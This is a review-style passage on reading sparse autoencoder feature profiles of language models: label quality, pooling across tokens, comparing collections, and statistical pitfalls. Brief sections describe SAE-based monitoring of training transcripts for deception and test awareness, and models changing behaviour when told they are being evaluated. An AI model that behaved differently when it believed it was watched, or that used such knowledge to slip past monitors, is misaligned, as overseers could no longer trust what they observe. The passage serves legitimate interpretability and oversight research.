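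Some of these failures come from the model that wrote the label. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared Neuronpedia's default labels, written by the small model GPT-4o mini, with labels by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On two layers of Gemma 2 9B, text based on the default labels activated the features strongly 21 and 28 percent of the time, compared with about 40 and 49 percent for the stronger models' labels. At one layer of Gemma 2 27B, however, GPT-5's labels did slightly worse than the default ones. One feature's default label was about web development and programming instructions. A sentence about HTML written from that label gave a strength of zero, while a sentence about the programming language Dart gave 135.5, above the feature's recorded maximum of 80.6.

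Different models can also write contradictory labels for one feature. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for finding such cases and sorting them by cause. Sometimes the labels miss a spelling pattern, such as a shared word ending, or miss the topic or tone. A better label can fix either problem. In other cases the feature's examples have no common pattern, and the reader should ignore the entry.

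A feature's label can also be checked against a description generated from the feature's direction alone, without example texts. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write such descriptions. On 1,000 features whose Neuronpedia labels had passed a strict quality check, their best version agreed with the existing label 56 percent of the time. A disagreement doesn't show which description is wrong, and the two are not fully independent because the model was trained on Neuronpedia's labels.

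Profiles also need labels that separate similar features. Three entries labelled "base64 strings" look repetitive and hide the useful information, which is how the features differ. Citing earlier work, Paulo and colleagues warn that many existing labels can't distinguish features with similar directions. Delisle and Tan test for this by including texts on which the labelled feature is inactive but one with a similar direction is active. A label that passes this test is more useful in a profile than one that has only been shown to distinguish the feature's texts from random text.

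It seems sensible to treat labels in this state as "brief interpretability anchors" rather than definitive names, following *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a paper on how AI agents use tools.

### How a reader can make a story from any list

Even if the labels were accurate, the reader might still be the one supplying the interpretation. Grindrod's random sample of Gemma features includes the labels "descriptions of visual attention or focus", "expressions of strong emotions and pleas for help or boundaries", and "references to mystical or spiritual experiences and their implications for personal transformation". If someone presented these three as the profile of "growing" in the sentence from *Moby-Dick*, a reader could conclude that the narrator is watching himself, is in distress, and feels that he is changing inwardly. That reading is arguably better literary criticism than the real profile,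 but it is worthless as evidence about the model because the labels have nothing to do with the sentence.

The trick works because the labels are vague, the reader already knows the sentence, and the three labels were picked from 25. Real profiles have far more labels to choose from. If an irrelevant label seems to fit a token one time in ten, a profile of 100 features will contain about ten that fit by accident, which is more than enough for a detailed and coherent story. A reader can also revise labels that don't fit. Grindrod had good reason to look at the examples for feature 3663, but he already knew which sentence the new label had to fit.

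### Three checks

The most basic check is to read the texts that activate a feature before relying on its label, including some that activate it about as strongly as the token in question does. Feature 3663 is at 8 percent of its maximum on "growing", so the relevant examples are weak activations rather than the strongest ones. Researchers routinely do some version of this. Kim and colleagues, for example, show 20 examples per feature, five from each quarter of its activations ranked by strength.

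Committing to a prediction before seeing the answer also helps. Kim and colleagues have users look for the pattern in the examples before they see any label, so that they can notice what the label misses. Automated label scoring uses the same idea, and both procedures deal with one feature at a time.

One could test a whole profile by hiding the token, giving a reader the labels and strengths, and asking what the token is and what kind of text surrounds it. With "growing", the feature for forms of "grow" would reveal the answer, so a fair test of the weaker features would have to leave it out. If readers are shown the text, they should see it only up to the token. That restriction would have prevented the mistake about the mouth. The closest published test is by Park and colleagues, whose students matched profiles to passages, but it used whole passages and random alternatives.

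The third check is to compare the real profile with a shuffled one. Researchers have done this for separate parts of the process. Paulo and colleagues tested random labels, which scored at chance. Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a language model whose weights they had shuffled. Many of its features responded to a single token, and the researchers could not find a sensible interpretation for most of the rest. This suggests that people who look at actual examples don't find meaning in everything. But someone who reads only labels lacks this protection, because a language model has already written a fluent label for each feature, whether or not the feature's examples had anything in common.

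No published study appears to have given readers real and shuffled profiles of single tokens without telling them which were which. In such a test, the shuffled profile should come from another token in the same passage and have a similar number of entries at similar strengths. If it came from a different text, readers could rule it out by topic alone. Readers would interpret both profiles and say which one belongs to the token. If they did no better than chance, that would mean their interpretations come mostly from the sentence rather than the features.

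## From tokens to a whole passage

The profile of one token is little help with questions about a whole reply, such as what its topic or style is, or whether it is correct. To answer these, researchers can pool the profiles of all the reply's tokens or train an SAE to describe longer stretches of text directly. Pooling works with any existing SAE, but it can only combine features that were active on individual tokens, and some properties of a reply may not activate a feature on any single token.

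### Four pooling rules

Suppose a passage has three tokens. Feature X has strengths of 9, 0 and 0 on them, and feature Y has strengths of 4, 4 and 4.

| Rule | Question it answers | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | Is the feature active anywhere in the passage? | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum | How strong is the feature at its strongest point? | 9 | 4 |
| Sum | How much of the feature is there in total? | 9 | 12 |
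| Mean | How strong is the feature on an average token? | 3 | 4 |

Feature X might respond to a surname that appears once, and feature Y to the topic of the passage. The maximum ranks X first, the sum and the mean rank Y first, and the union doesn't rank them. The sum and the mean always give the same order within one passage, because the mean is the sum divided by the number of tokens. The choice between them matters when comparing passages of different lengths.

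Length biases the union because every extra token is another chance for a feature to fire. If a feature is active at random on one token in 1,000, it has a 1 percent chance of entering the union of a 10-token passage and a 63 percent chance for a passage of 1,000 tokens. The union of a long document therefore contains many features that have little to do with it. Sums also grow with length, and repeating a passage doubles all of them. The maximum tends to rise too. The mean doesn't automatically grow with length, but it dilutes features that fire on only a few tokens. If the passage had 100 tokens and X were still active on only one, its mean would drop from 3 to 0.09.

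Dividing by length doesn't remove every effect of length, because long texts also differ in content. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, averaged feature strengths over pairs of chatbot replies from a dataset in which people had chosen the less harmful reply. The rejected replies scored higher on features for crime and violence, as expected, but also on "transition words and phrases" and "legal and formal language". They were also longer, averaging 49 tokens against 38. The difference in length was more closely related to the differences in the transition and legal features than to those in the safety-related features. A one-sentence reply needs few transition words, so the mean still partly measured length.

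No rule does best in every test. Jiang and colleagues used the maximum to compare documents. *Latent Terms* (2026), on document search, reports slightly better results with the sum and suggests that repeated weak activations add up to useful evidence. *CASPER* (2025), a search method for scientific papers, takes the maximum for single words, which can matter even if they appear once, and the sum for research concepts, which matter more when they recur throughout a paper. For sorting texts into classes, *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) added up each feature's strengths and then reduced the total to on or off, which amounts to a union. This method did better than using the model's activations or counting words.

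All these rules treat every token alike, although some tokens carry more information about the passage than others. The activations at a full stop, for example, can hold a summary of the sentence before it. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared ways of pooling activations to detect environmental, social and governance topics. Taking the maximum worked best for social and governance topics, but for environmental ones, using only the last token worked better than taking the maximum or the mean.

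### Properties that no token shows

One chatbot replied, "The highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9 is 95," when the correct answer is 88. The error lies in how "95" relates to the condition before it, not in any single word. The model could represent this relation in its activation at "95" or at the full stop, because attention lets it compare the two. But the SAE can list only a limited number of features per token, and its training favours those that best reconstruct that token's activation, much of which concerns the current word and the next one.

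A property that adds a little to every activation can therefore never appear in the list. For example, suppose a property contributes 0.4 along some direction on each of 100 tokens, and its feature has a threshold of 0.5. The feature is never active, so the union of active features omits it, and its maximum, sum and mean are all zero. If we average the 100 activations before encoding them, the property still contributes 0.4, while a word that contributed 9 on one token now contributes only 0.09. Training an SAE on such averages therefore favors learning a feature for the property over learning one for the word.

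### SAEs trained on a whole turn

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, trained SAEs in this way. Their unit is a turn, meaning one message from the user or the assistant. For a turn with n tokens, they compute the mean activation and train the SAE to reconstruct it:

x̄ = (1/n) Σ x_t

L = ‖x̄ − dec(enc(x̄))‖²

Here enc and dec are the usual encoder and decoder. The mean has as many numbers as a single activation, so nothing else about the SAE has to change. The activations come from layer 19 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, on the assistant's turns in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of chatbot conversations. The dictionary has 32,768 features, and BatchTopK keeps an average of 128 active per turn. The training data contained about 1.58 million turns and 266 million tokens, an average of 168 tokens per turn.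 For a turn of that length, a per-token SAE with the same settings would produce about 21,500 nonzero entries, while the turn-averaged SAE produces about 128.

For the reply about 95, the strongest turn-averaged features included "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles" and one for confidently stating false mathematical facts. Der and colleagues also summed the per-token features across tokens and kept the top 128. That list had features for digits and numerical reasoning but none for errors.

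The puzzle feature may detect the puzzle itself rather than the error. Both of its printed examples are wrong answers to puzzles of this kind, but if the model usually gets these puzzles wrong, a feature for the puzzle would have the same examples and probably the same label. Changing "95" to "88" and checking whether the feature switches off would separate the two explanations. The other feature is better evidence of error detection, since one of its examples is the claim that 119 is the largest prime below 100.

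Der and colleagues chose this case and several others by hand to show the contrast. In one of the others, an outline for a blog post on car safety activated turn-averaged features for automotive advice and regulatory compliance. The pooled per-token list had neither, though it included a feature for the word "design". The approach also worked on documents about 150 times longer than the average training turn. For a 30,000-token paper on rendering grass, the turn-averaged features covered computer graphics and the pooled ones did not, though one turn-averaged label, "Video game mechanics, tips, and lore explanations", fits the paper only loosely.

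Averaging increases the reconstruction error. The table gives each error as a fraction of the vectors' average squared length, so an SAE that always returned zero would have an error of 1.

| SAE | Features | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 32,768 | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token | 32,768 | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested, equal parts | 16,384 + 16,384 | 0.116 | 0.167 |
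| Nested, smaller inner part | 8,192 + 24,576 | 0.120 | 0.169 |
| Two separate SAEs | 16,384 + 16,384 | 0.128 | 0.212 |

The turn-averaged SAE reconstructs single-token activations less accurately than simply returning zero would. The per-token SAE has more than twice its usual reconstruction error on averages, because an average is unlike any activation it was trained on. A reader therefore can't trust the profile that an SAE from a public collection gives for the mean activation of a passage.

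The nested SAE is an attempt to cover both levels with one dictionary. Its loss has two parts:

L = Σ ‖x_t − x̂_t‖² + α‖x̄ − x̂_inner‖²

In the first part, all the features reconstruct each token, and in the second, the inner features alone reconstruct the mean. With α = 1, the nested SAE came close to both specialised SAEs, and it had features for the error in the number puzzle. The last row of the table shows a simpler design, with one SAE for the mean and another for each token's difference from it. These two SAEs share the budget of 128 active features, and both reconstruction errors are higher.

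### Two tests with opposite results

Der and colleagues also compared the lists on 2,000 turns they had not used in training, with the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge. In the matching test, the judge read the labels for one turn and had to pick that turn from ten candidates. In the coverage tests, it read a summary of the turn and decided which list of labels described the turn more completely. Claude had written the summary by filling in 24 fields, such as topic, tone, persona and intent. Instead of using the judge, a further measure computed the similarity between text embeddings of the labels and of the summary.

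| Feature list | Turns matched correctly | Paired comparisons won | Average rank among five lists | Similarity to summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% | 2.03 | 0.663 |
| Per-token, maximum | 95.0% | 67.0% | 2.47 | 0.617 |
| Per-token, sum | 87.0% | 60.2% | 2.36 | 0.647 |
| Nested, sum | 70.6% | 31.5% | 3.36 | 0.658 |
| Nested, maximum | 57.3% | 3.4% | 4.79 | 0.640 |

The judge preferred the turn-averaged list to the per-token list pooled by maximum in 79.7 percent of direct comparisons. Anthropic's short account of the work reports a 77 percent preference over per-token features.

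The tests disagree about which list is best because they reward different information. One rare detail is enough to pick a turn out of ten random ones, as when a label mentions Roman numerals and only one candidate has any. The maximum favours such details, which averaging removes. The coverage tests reward a list for touching on many general properties, and most details were left out of the summary because Claude was told not to quote or paraphrase the turn. Per-token features with the maximum are therefore better for tracing a particular passage, while turn-averaged features are better for getting an overview of a reply.

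The matching result is firmer than the coverage result because every matching trial has a right answer. The coverage result depends on which list the judge model prefers, and that preference changed with the setup. Der and colleagues tried writing the start of the judge's answer for it, a common way to get answers in a fixed format. Sonnet preferred the turn-averaged list over the maximum-pooled one 74.8 percent of the time without this start, but only 50.6 percent with it, which is about chance. The smaller model Haiku shifted in the opposite direction, from 67.8 percent without the start to 84.4 percent with it. Three of the four setups favour turn-averaged features, so the direction is plausible, but the size of the advantage is not well established.

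The labels may also account for part of the judge's preference. For turn-averaged features, the labelling model received whole turns, each with a single strength. For per-token features, it received individual tokens marked by strength. Its labels would therefore tend to describe replies in the first case and words in the second, and the summary describes a reply. The judge receives only the labels and the summary, not the activations, so its preference can show that one list is a better description but not that the language model represents the properties in that description.

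Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, provide evidence that depends less on a judge's preference. They trained SAEs on the mean activations of chunks of 32 to 512 tokens of ordinary text and compared them with per-token SAEs trained on the same data. One test was for backtracking, where a writer abandons a plan and tries another. "Wait" often signals this, but it also appears in "Please wait by the entrance". When they rewrote passages without such cue words, the best chunk feature still detected 66 percent of the backtracking, while the features of both kinds of per-token SAE detected under 5 percent. With the cue words left in, a per-token SAE had the best overall score across the five kinds of reasoning they tested. So pooled token features can be good at detecting a property of a passage when specific words signal it.

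Averaging keeps some local information, such as formatting and common words. Wang and colleagues therefore also trained an SAE to take one chunk and predict the mean of a neighbouring chunk, which the language model had processed separately. Only information common to both chunks helps with this prediction. In a test of finding another chunk of the same document that shared few words with the first, this SAE placed the right chunk in the top five 77.0 percent of the time, compared with 64.1 percent for the best per-token SAE.

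### Features that persist from token to token

That per-token SAE was a Temporal SAE, a method from Bhalla and colleagues. It still produces a profile for every token, but its training encourages some features to stay steady from token to token. Bhalla and colleagues reserve 20 percent of the dictionary for these "high-level" features and leave the other 80 percent free to follow individual words. The high-level features must reconstruct as much of the activation as they can on their own, and the full dictionary reconstructs all of it.

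An extra term in the loss compares neighbouring tokens. Let z_i be the strengths of the high-level features on a token from text i, z′_i their strengths on the token just before it, and s the cosine similarity between two such lists. For a batch of N pairs, the term is

−(1/N) Σ_i log [exp s(z_i, z′_i) / Σ_j exp s(z_i, z′_j)]

plus the same expression with the two tokens' roles exchanged. The loss is low when a token's high-level profile resembles that of its neighbour more than those of tokens from other texts. The comparison with other texts is essential, since otherwise the features could satisfy the loss by never changing at all.

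On Gemma 2 2B, the Temporal SAE explained 75 percent of the variance in activations, compared with 75 and 76 percent for standard SAEs. Simple classifiers were better at identifying a question's subject when they used the Temporal SAE's features, with little or no loss of accuracy on parts of speech. Bhalla and colleagues also joined passages from Newton's *Principia*, a genetics question and the *Bhagavad Gita* into one text. The Temporal SAE's strongest features changed where the passages met, while those of a standard SAE flickered from token to token. In another joined text, a few of the Temporal SAE's features stayed active after their topic had ended, possibly because the model itself still carried the earlier context.

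Steady features make pooling safer for a reader, since the sum and the maximum are more likely to agree on them. But Der and colleagues point out that features for general concepts often fire at scattered positions, which a method based on adjacent tokens doesn't encourage. The division into two groups may also be unreliable. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, trained Temporal SAEs and found no clear difference between the groups in how long their signals lasted. In the small model Pythia-160M, the high-level features changed more abruptly than the others, the reverse of what Bhalla and colleagues had reported.

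Luo and colleagues instead let training decide how long each feature should last. Each feature has a state h, which carries over part of its previous value and adds part of its current strength a:

h(t) = λh(t−1) + (1 − λ)a(t)

This is a running mean in which older tokens count for less. The weight of earlier tokens halves after one token when λ = 0.5 and after about 69 tokens when λ = 0.99. The SAE learns a separate λ for each feature, so each feature in effect has its own pooling window. The slowest features tracked the subject of a text nearly as well as features selected using subject labels, but they were harder to describe. On Gemma 2 2B, the labels describing them scored 0.79, compared with 0.89 for the fast features. The slow features also tend to fire on punctuation and conjunctions, so dropping those tokens before pooling may remove much of the information about the topic.

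### Separating context from news

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, trace the problem to an assumption in the SAE loss. The loss adds up separate terms for each token, which implicitly assumes that the concepts on one token are independent of those on the next. In the models they studied, activations were far from independent, and the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80 percent of the variance in an activation. Activations also grew more complex further into a text, but a standard SAE has the same limit on active features throughout.

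Temporal Feature Analysis, an alternative to the ordinary SAE, splits each activation into a predictable part and a novel part. An attention layer computes the predictable part from the earlier tokens, using the current activation to weight them by relevance. A standard SAE then encodes the rest. The total error is about the same as for an ordinary SAE, at 0.139 for both on web text. The predictable part makes up 74 to 81 percent of the reconstruction by vector length, so most of what an ordinary profile describes on each token is context carried over from earlier tokens.

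Lubana and colleagues then separated the slow and fast changes in the activations and measured how closely each kind of code matched them, where 1 is a perfect match. The predictable part scored 0.75 on the slow changes, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for standard SAEs. Standard SAEs matched the fast changes better, at 0.54. In stories, the predictable parts of two tokens were much more alike when the tokens came from the same event. Standard features mostly grouped tokens by word, putting every "and" together regardless of what was happening. In chat conversations, only the predictable part cleanly separated the user's words from the assistant's.

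Lubana and colleagues also tried sentences that mislead the reader, such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb. The relations among the predictable parts of the phrases hardly changed between these sentences and clear versions such as "The sailors man the boat", while the relations among standard features changed a lot. They take this as a sign that the predictable part captures the correct structure, but a component that did not respond to the ambiguity would give the same result.

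The predictable part is hard to read as a profile because nothing limits how many of its features are active. Lubana and colleagues demonstrate automatic labelling only for the novel part, which behaves much like an ordinary SAE. The method also worked less well in a deep layer of Llama, where the novel part accounted for most of the reconstruction. The method may be most useful for deciding where to divide a text before pooling. A chat turn can contain several events or topics, and averaging over the whole turn blurs them together. Boundaries taken from the predictable part would let a reader pool each event separately and still use the labelled features of an ordinary SAE.

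## Comparing the profiles of different inputs

Even a well-pooled profile can be hard to interpret on its own. Suppose the profile of a chatbot's reply contains features for polite phrasing, numbered lists and expressions of doubt. A reader can't tell whether any of these is unusual without seeing the profiles of other replies. If nine replies in ten have the same features, the features describe chatbots in general. Comparing profiles also removes features that are active on nearly every text, so nobody has to decide in advance which dense features to filter out.

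### Measures of overlap and difference

For two profiles, the simplest measure is Jaccard overlap, the number of features that both active sets contain divided by the number that either contains:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If features {1, 2, 3, 4} are active on one text and {3, 4, 5, 6} on another, the texts share two of six features, so their overlap is 2/6, or about 0.33. This measure gives every feature equal weight, so if ten dense features are also active on both texts, the overlap rises to 12/16, or 0.75, even though the texts are no more alike in content. Overlap can also show whether texts that people put in one category share features.

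One can compare two collections of texts by how often each feature is active in them. If a feature for tables is active in 300 of 1,000 replies from one chatbot and 50 of 1,000 from another, the difference in firing frequency is 25 percentage points. This measure favours common features. A feature that rises from 0 to 1 percent ranks far below one that rises from 40 to 50 percent, even if the rarer feature matters more.

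Within one collection, a reader may want to know which features tend to occur together. Normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) compares how often two features share a text with how often they would do so by chance:

NPMI(i, j) = ln[p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] / −ln p(i, j)

Here p(i) is the share of texts on which feature i is active, and p(i, j) is the share on which both features are active. The NPMI is 1 if the features always occur together, 0 if they are independent, and −1 if they never occur together. Suppose each of two features is active on 20 of 1,000 texts, and ten of those texts have both. If the features were independent, the expected number of shared texts would be 0.4, so the NPMI is ln 25 / ln 100, or 0.70. The share of texts with one feature that also have the other is a misleading measure of association, because it will be high for almost any feature paired with one that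 is active on 90 percent of texts.

### What sets two collections apart

Jiang and colleagues used all three measures on their max-pooled Llama 3.3 70B profiles. For each of four tasks, they started with data where they knew the right answer.

The first task was to describe how two collections of texts differ. In one test, the researchers compared film descriptions from a single genre with 500 from other genres. In another, they had GPT-4o rewrite 500 chatbot replies in 13 different tones and compared each set with the originals. GPT-5 then rated how well the five features with the largest frequency differences matched the true answer, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for something related and 0 otherwise. The features averaged 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones, so they did find real differences. When GPT-5 was given both collections and asked for the main difference, its answers scored higher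 for genres, at 0.90, and slightly lower for tones, at 0.78.

On chatbot replies with no known answer, however, the hypotheses from features had larger verified differences on average than those from two competing methods. For example, GPT-OSS-120B used tables 38 percentage points more often than the next model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro opened with phrases like "Of course!" 51 points more often. To produce the hypotheses from features, a language model relabelled the 200 features with the largest differences and condensed them into at most ten hypotheses. A judge model then checked each hypothesis against every reply. In the two competing methods, a language model listed differences between replies to the same prompt, then either summarised or clustered them.

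Using features also took fewer tokens:

| Comparison | Features | Language model, summarised | Language model, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model against nine others | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| LLaVA-Next against Vicuna-7B | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| Prompts that mention testing or deployment | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

The claim that features cost 2 to 8 times less is based on these figures. But the figures count tokens, and a token processed by Llama 70B may not cost the same as one processed by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was used for the rest of the work. The saving is largest when many models are compared, because a profile can be reused in every comparison, while the competing methods have to process the replies again each time.

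The advantage in quality has not held up as well. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, improved the language-model method and compared it with an adapted version of the feature method, using 1,000 prompts to find differences and another 500 to test them. The two methods were about equally accurate but found different things. When a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began using more tables, the language-model method reported tables that organise information, while the feature method led to a hypothesis about pipe and hyphen characters. Only the language-model method detected that one fine-tuned model's average reply had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

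Kempf and colleagues also point out a weakness in ranking hypotheses by frequency difference. A behaviour that appears in 10 percent of reply pairs and always comes from the same model gives a difference of 10 points, as does one that appears in every pair and comes from that model only 55 percent of the time. In their test on a model trained to give risky financial advice, the hypothesis about harmful advice was always right about which model a reply came from, but it applied to just 3.4 percent of pairs. Ranking by frequency difference would place this hypothesis, arguably the most important one, below many trivial changes of style.

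### Features that occur together

The second task was to find unexpected links within one collection. Jiang and colleagues added ten texts with a planted link to 990 ordinary ones. In one version the ten were Croatian texts full of emojis, in another they discussed baseball rules in slang, and in a third they argued for conservative economic views in an academic tone. The researchers then looked for pairs of features with a high NPMI but dissimilar labels, since a link between similar labels such as "dog" and "pet" would be expected.

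The feature method recovered the planted links. A language model given the whole collection found them only sometimes, and its answers changed with the order of the texts. In a larger collection where 1 percent of texts were planted, the model was given ten batches of 1,000 texts and identified baseball slang in all ten, but Croatian emojis in only one. However, the feature method can find only concepts in its dictionary. With a dictionary of 16,000 features for Gemma 2 2B, which had no labels containing "Croatian" or "Slavic", the method recovered none of the links.

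Recovery here means that relevant pairs were among those the method returned. Someone still has to recognise them, and the researchers knew which keywords to look for. For data with nothing planted in it, they relabelled the features in each pair and had a judge check every text. The pairs found using features were generally more strongly linked than those from the language model or a statistical topic model. In a collection of internet comments, features for offensive language occurred with features for race, gender and religion.

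The best example comes from the training data of Tulu-3, an open model fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B. In a sample of 10,000 prompts and responses, features for mathematics, lists and LaTeX (a typesetting language) in the prompt occurred with features for "hope" in the response. The texts were mathematics problems whose answers included the sentence "I hope it is correct." Tulu-3's developers had told the model that generated this data to include that sentence. Jiang and colleagues then compared prompts whose responses contained the sentence with prompts whose responses did not, and proposed five properties of a prompt that might trigger it.

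To test these, they gave Tulu-3 new prompts that varied the five properties. It had learned to produce the sentence when a problem had several parts and involved a character. Some programming problems with those properties also triggered the sentence, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never produced it. The feature comparison suggested the hypothesis, but the evidence that Tulu-3 had learned the habit came from changing the prompts and observing the responses, so it doesn't depend on the feature labels being right.

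### Grouping and searching texts

For the third task, Jiang and colleagues grouped texts by the Jaccard overlap of their active sets. They tested this on 960 generated news paragraphs that varied independently in topic, sentiment, writing style and whether they were about the past, present or future. When they kept only the features relevant to one of these properties, the groups matched that property more precisely than groups made with text embeddings, which mostly followed topic whatever the instruction.

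The method's groups did not match human sentiment and emotion labels on two collections of Twitter posts, for any choice of features the researchers tried. General-purpose embeddings failed as well. Jaccard overlap counts features, so its results depend on how finely the dictionary divides each subject. If a dictionary has many features for sadness and few for surprise, two sad posts may share almost no features and end up in different groups.

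The fourth task was to search for texts by a property such as tone or reasoning style. For each query, the researchers selected features with relevant labels and ranked texts by a weighted sum of those features' strengths. They used six collections of 10,000 texts with 30 to 50 queries each, and a language model decided which texts were relevant. The strongest competing method combined an OpenAI text embedding with example phrases that a language model wrote for each query. The scores are mean average precision, which is 1 when every relevant text ranks above every irrelevant one.

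| Collection | Embedding with phrases | Features | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot prompts | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.470 |
| Chatbot responses | 0.373 | 0.418 | 0.476 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.396 |
| The Pile (mixed texts) | 0.446 | 0.443 | 0.530 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.585 |
| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 | 0.496 |

Features did clearly better than the embedding on three collections and clearly worse on one. Combining the two rankings worked better than either alone on every collection except reasoning traces, which suggests that the two methods find different texts. For example, on a query for responses stuck in a loop, the embedding returned texts about repetition and scored 0.129, while the features returned text that repeated itself and scored 0.532. But on a query for prompts that ask for a story, features scored 0.110 and the embedding scored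 0.719. The top feature's label described requests for creative writing, so a label can fit a query well and still be a poor guide to which texts activate the feature.

### Contrastive prompts

Two collections of real texts usually differ in many ways. Contrastive prompts are meant to avoid this by differing only in the property of interest. A researcher runs both prompts of a pair through the model, subtracts one profile from the other, and repeats this for many pairs. Features for the shared wording mostly cancel, and features that differ consistently across pairs are candidates for representing the property.

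Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes how researchers used this method before the model's release. They trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and checked that it still worked on later versions from the same training run. An automated pipeline then built contrastive pairs for concepts including deception, distress and awareness of being tested, and used the pairs to find the corresponding features. The researchers tracked these features on a fraction of the transcripts from training. Where the features suggested a problem, another pipeline built on Claude filtered the transcripts for notable cases.

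This reduces an unmanageable profile to a short watch list, but it finds only what is on the list. In a later note, Anthropic described contrastive prompts as one of several workarounds it had tried with varying success, and said that studying transcripts through SAE features was still unwieldy.

It is also hard to write two prompts that differ in only one respect. In a separate experiment on the same model, Anthropic contrasted a sentence saying that the assistant is undergoing testing in a simulated conversation with one saying that it is having a conversation. The first sentence is longer and also introduces the idea of simulation. As a control, the researchers built pairs with a similar structure but no relevant meaning, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Changing the model's activations along the directions from these control pairs affected its behaviour much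 less than changing them along the testing direction, so the testing direction's effect was not due to the intervention alone. The experiment used raw activations instead of features, but the same control applies equally well to features.

A result from Jiang and colleagues shows why a second comparison is useful. When they told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being evaluated, its solutions to programming problems became more structured, with step-by-step analysis 22 points more common than without the message. Telling the model that it was deployed in production made a similar step-by-step style 18 points more common. Most of the change may therefore come from adding any such message, rather than from mentioning evaluation in particular.

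### Differences that only accompany the property

Features that separate two groups may respond to something that is only correlated with the property of interest. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) looked for features of good reasoning and then tested the features they found. They started with solutions that a language model had written during reinforcement learning, each with a reward between −1 and 3. They labeled 1,000 solutions with rewards of at least 2 as good and 1,000 with rewards of at most 0.5 as bad, then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for these texts.

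They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is near 1 for tight, distinct groups and near 0 for groups that overlap. With all the features, the score was 0.005. It rose to 0.79 after they kept only the features that individually distinguished good from bad and projected the result onto a map. A reader who saw only the second score might conclude that the SAE had found the model's representation of sound reasoning.

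The controls, however, showed that much of the difference between "good" and "bad" solutions was whether the model had finished. The researchers gave simple classifiers only the text and measured how often they ranked a random good solution above a random bad one, where chance is 0.5. A classifier based on words and phrases scored 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out texts. One given only the length, whether the reasoning section was closed, and whether there was a boxed final answer scored 0.70. A boxed answer appeared in 99 percent of the good solutions and 69 percent of the bad ones.

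The researchers repeated the procedure with an SAE from Llama Scope, which was trained on ordinary text. No feature passed their threshold for distinguishing the groups, and even the 50 features that differed most between the groups gave a silhouette score of 0.02. So the score of 0.79 depended on training the SAE and selecting features on the same texts used to compute the score.

The evidence that completeness in particular explains the separation is less firm. The score of 0.70 has an uncertainty of ±0.20, and all the results come from single runs. When Nagilla and colleagues removed the formatting cues from the text, the word-based classifier scored about as well as before, so the groups must also differ in other vocabulary. The safer conclusion is that surface text is enough to tell the groups apart, so the fact that the features also separate them isn't evidence that the features represent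 reasoning.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, found the same kind of problem across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, they selected the 100 features that differed most between reasoning and other text, then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature into text without any reasoning. This activated 45 to 90 percent of the features, depending on the combination. For the rest, a language model wrote counterexamples, including paraphrases that kept the reasoning but did not activate the feature, and no feature passed all the tests.

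They offer an explanation based on sparsity. Suppose a cue such as "wait" contributes 0.5 along one direction, while the rest of the reasoning contributes a vector of length 2 spread evenly over 100 directions, or 0.2 along each. An SAE that zeroes out anything below 0.3 will keep the cue and lose the rest, although the rest is four times as long. They also pool tokens by taking the maximum, which adds to the effect because one "wait" can set a feature's score for a whole text. The tests are strict, and a feature that responds to "wait" may still be a useful sign of reasoning in ordinary transcripts, as it was for backtracking.

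### Testing tens of thousands of features

Chance alone can also produce differences. If a researcher tests 65,536 features at the usual 5 percent level and none of them truly differs, about 3,300 will appear to. Looking only at the largest differences makes this worse. Suppose 10,000 independent features are each active on 10 percent of texts in two collections. The largest difference will typically be about 16 percentage points with 100 texts in each collection, and about 5 with 1,000. Testing pairs of features produces far more chance differences, since a dictionary of 65,536 features has more than two billion pairs.

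*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) argues that the common ways of validating features, including correlation with task labels, don't control the false discovery rate, the share of reported findings that are false. It proposes a statistical method called knockoffs, which generates an artificial copy of each feature. The copy relates to the other features in the same way but carries no information of its own about the outcome, and the method accepts a feature only if it does sufficiently better than its copy. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) likewise recommends that researchers who use SAEs to generate many hypotheses also use formal tests designed for large numbers of variables.

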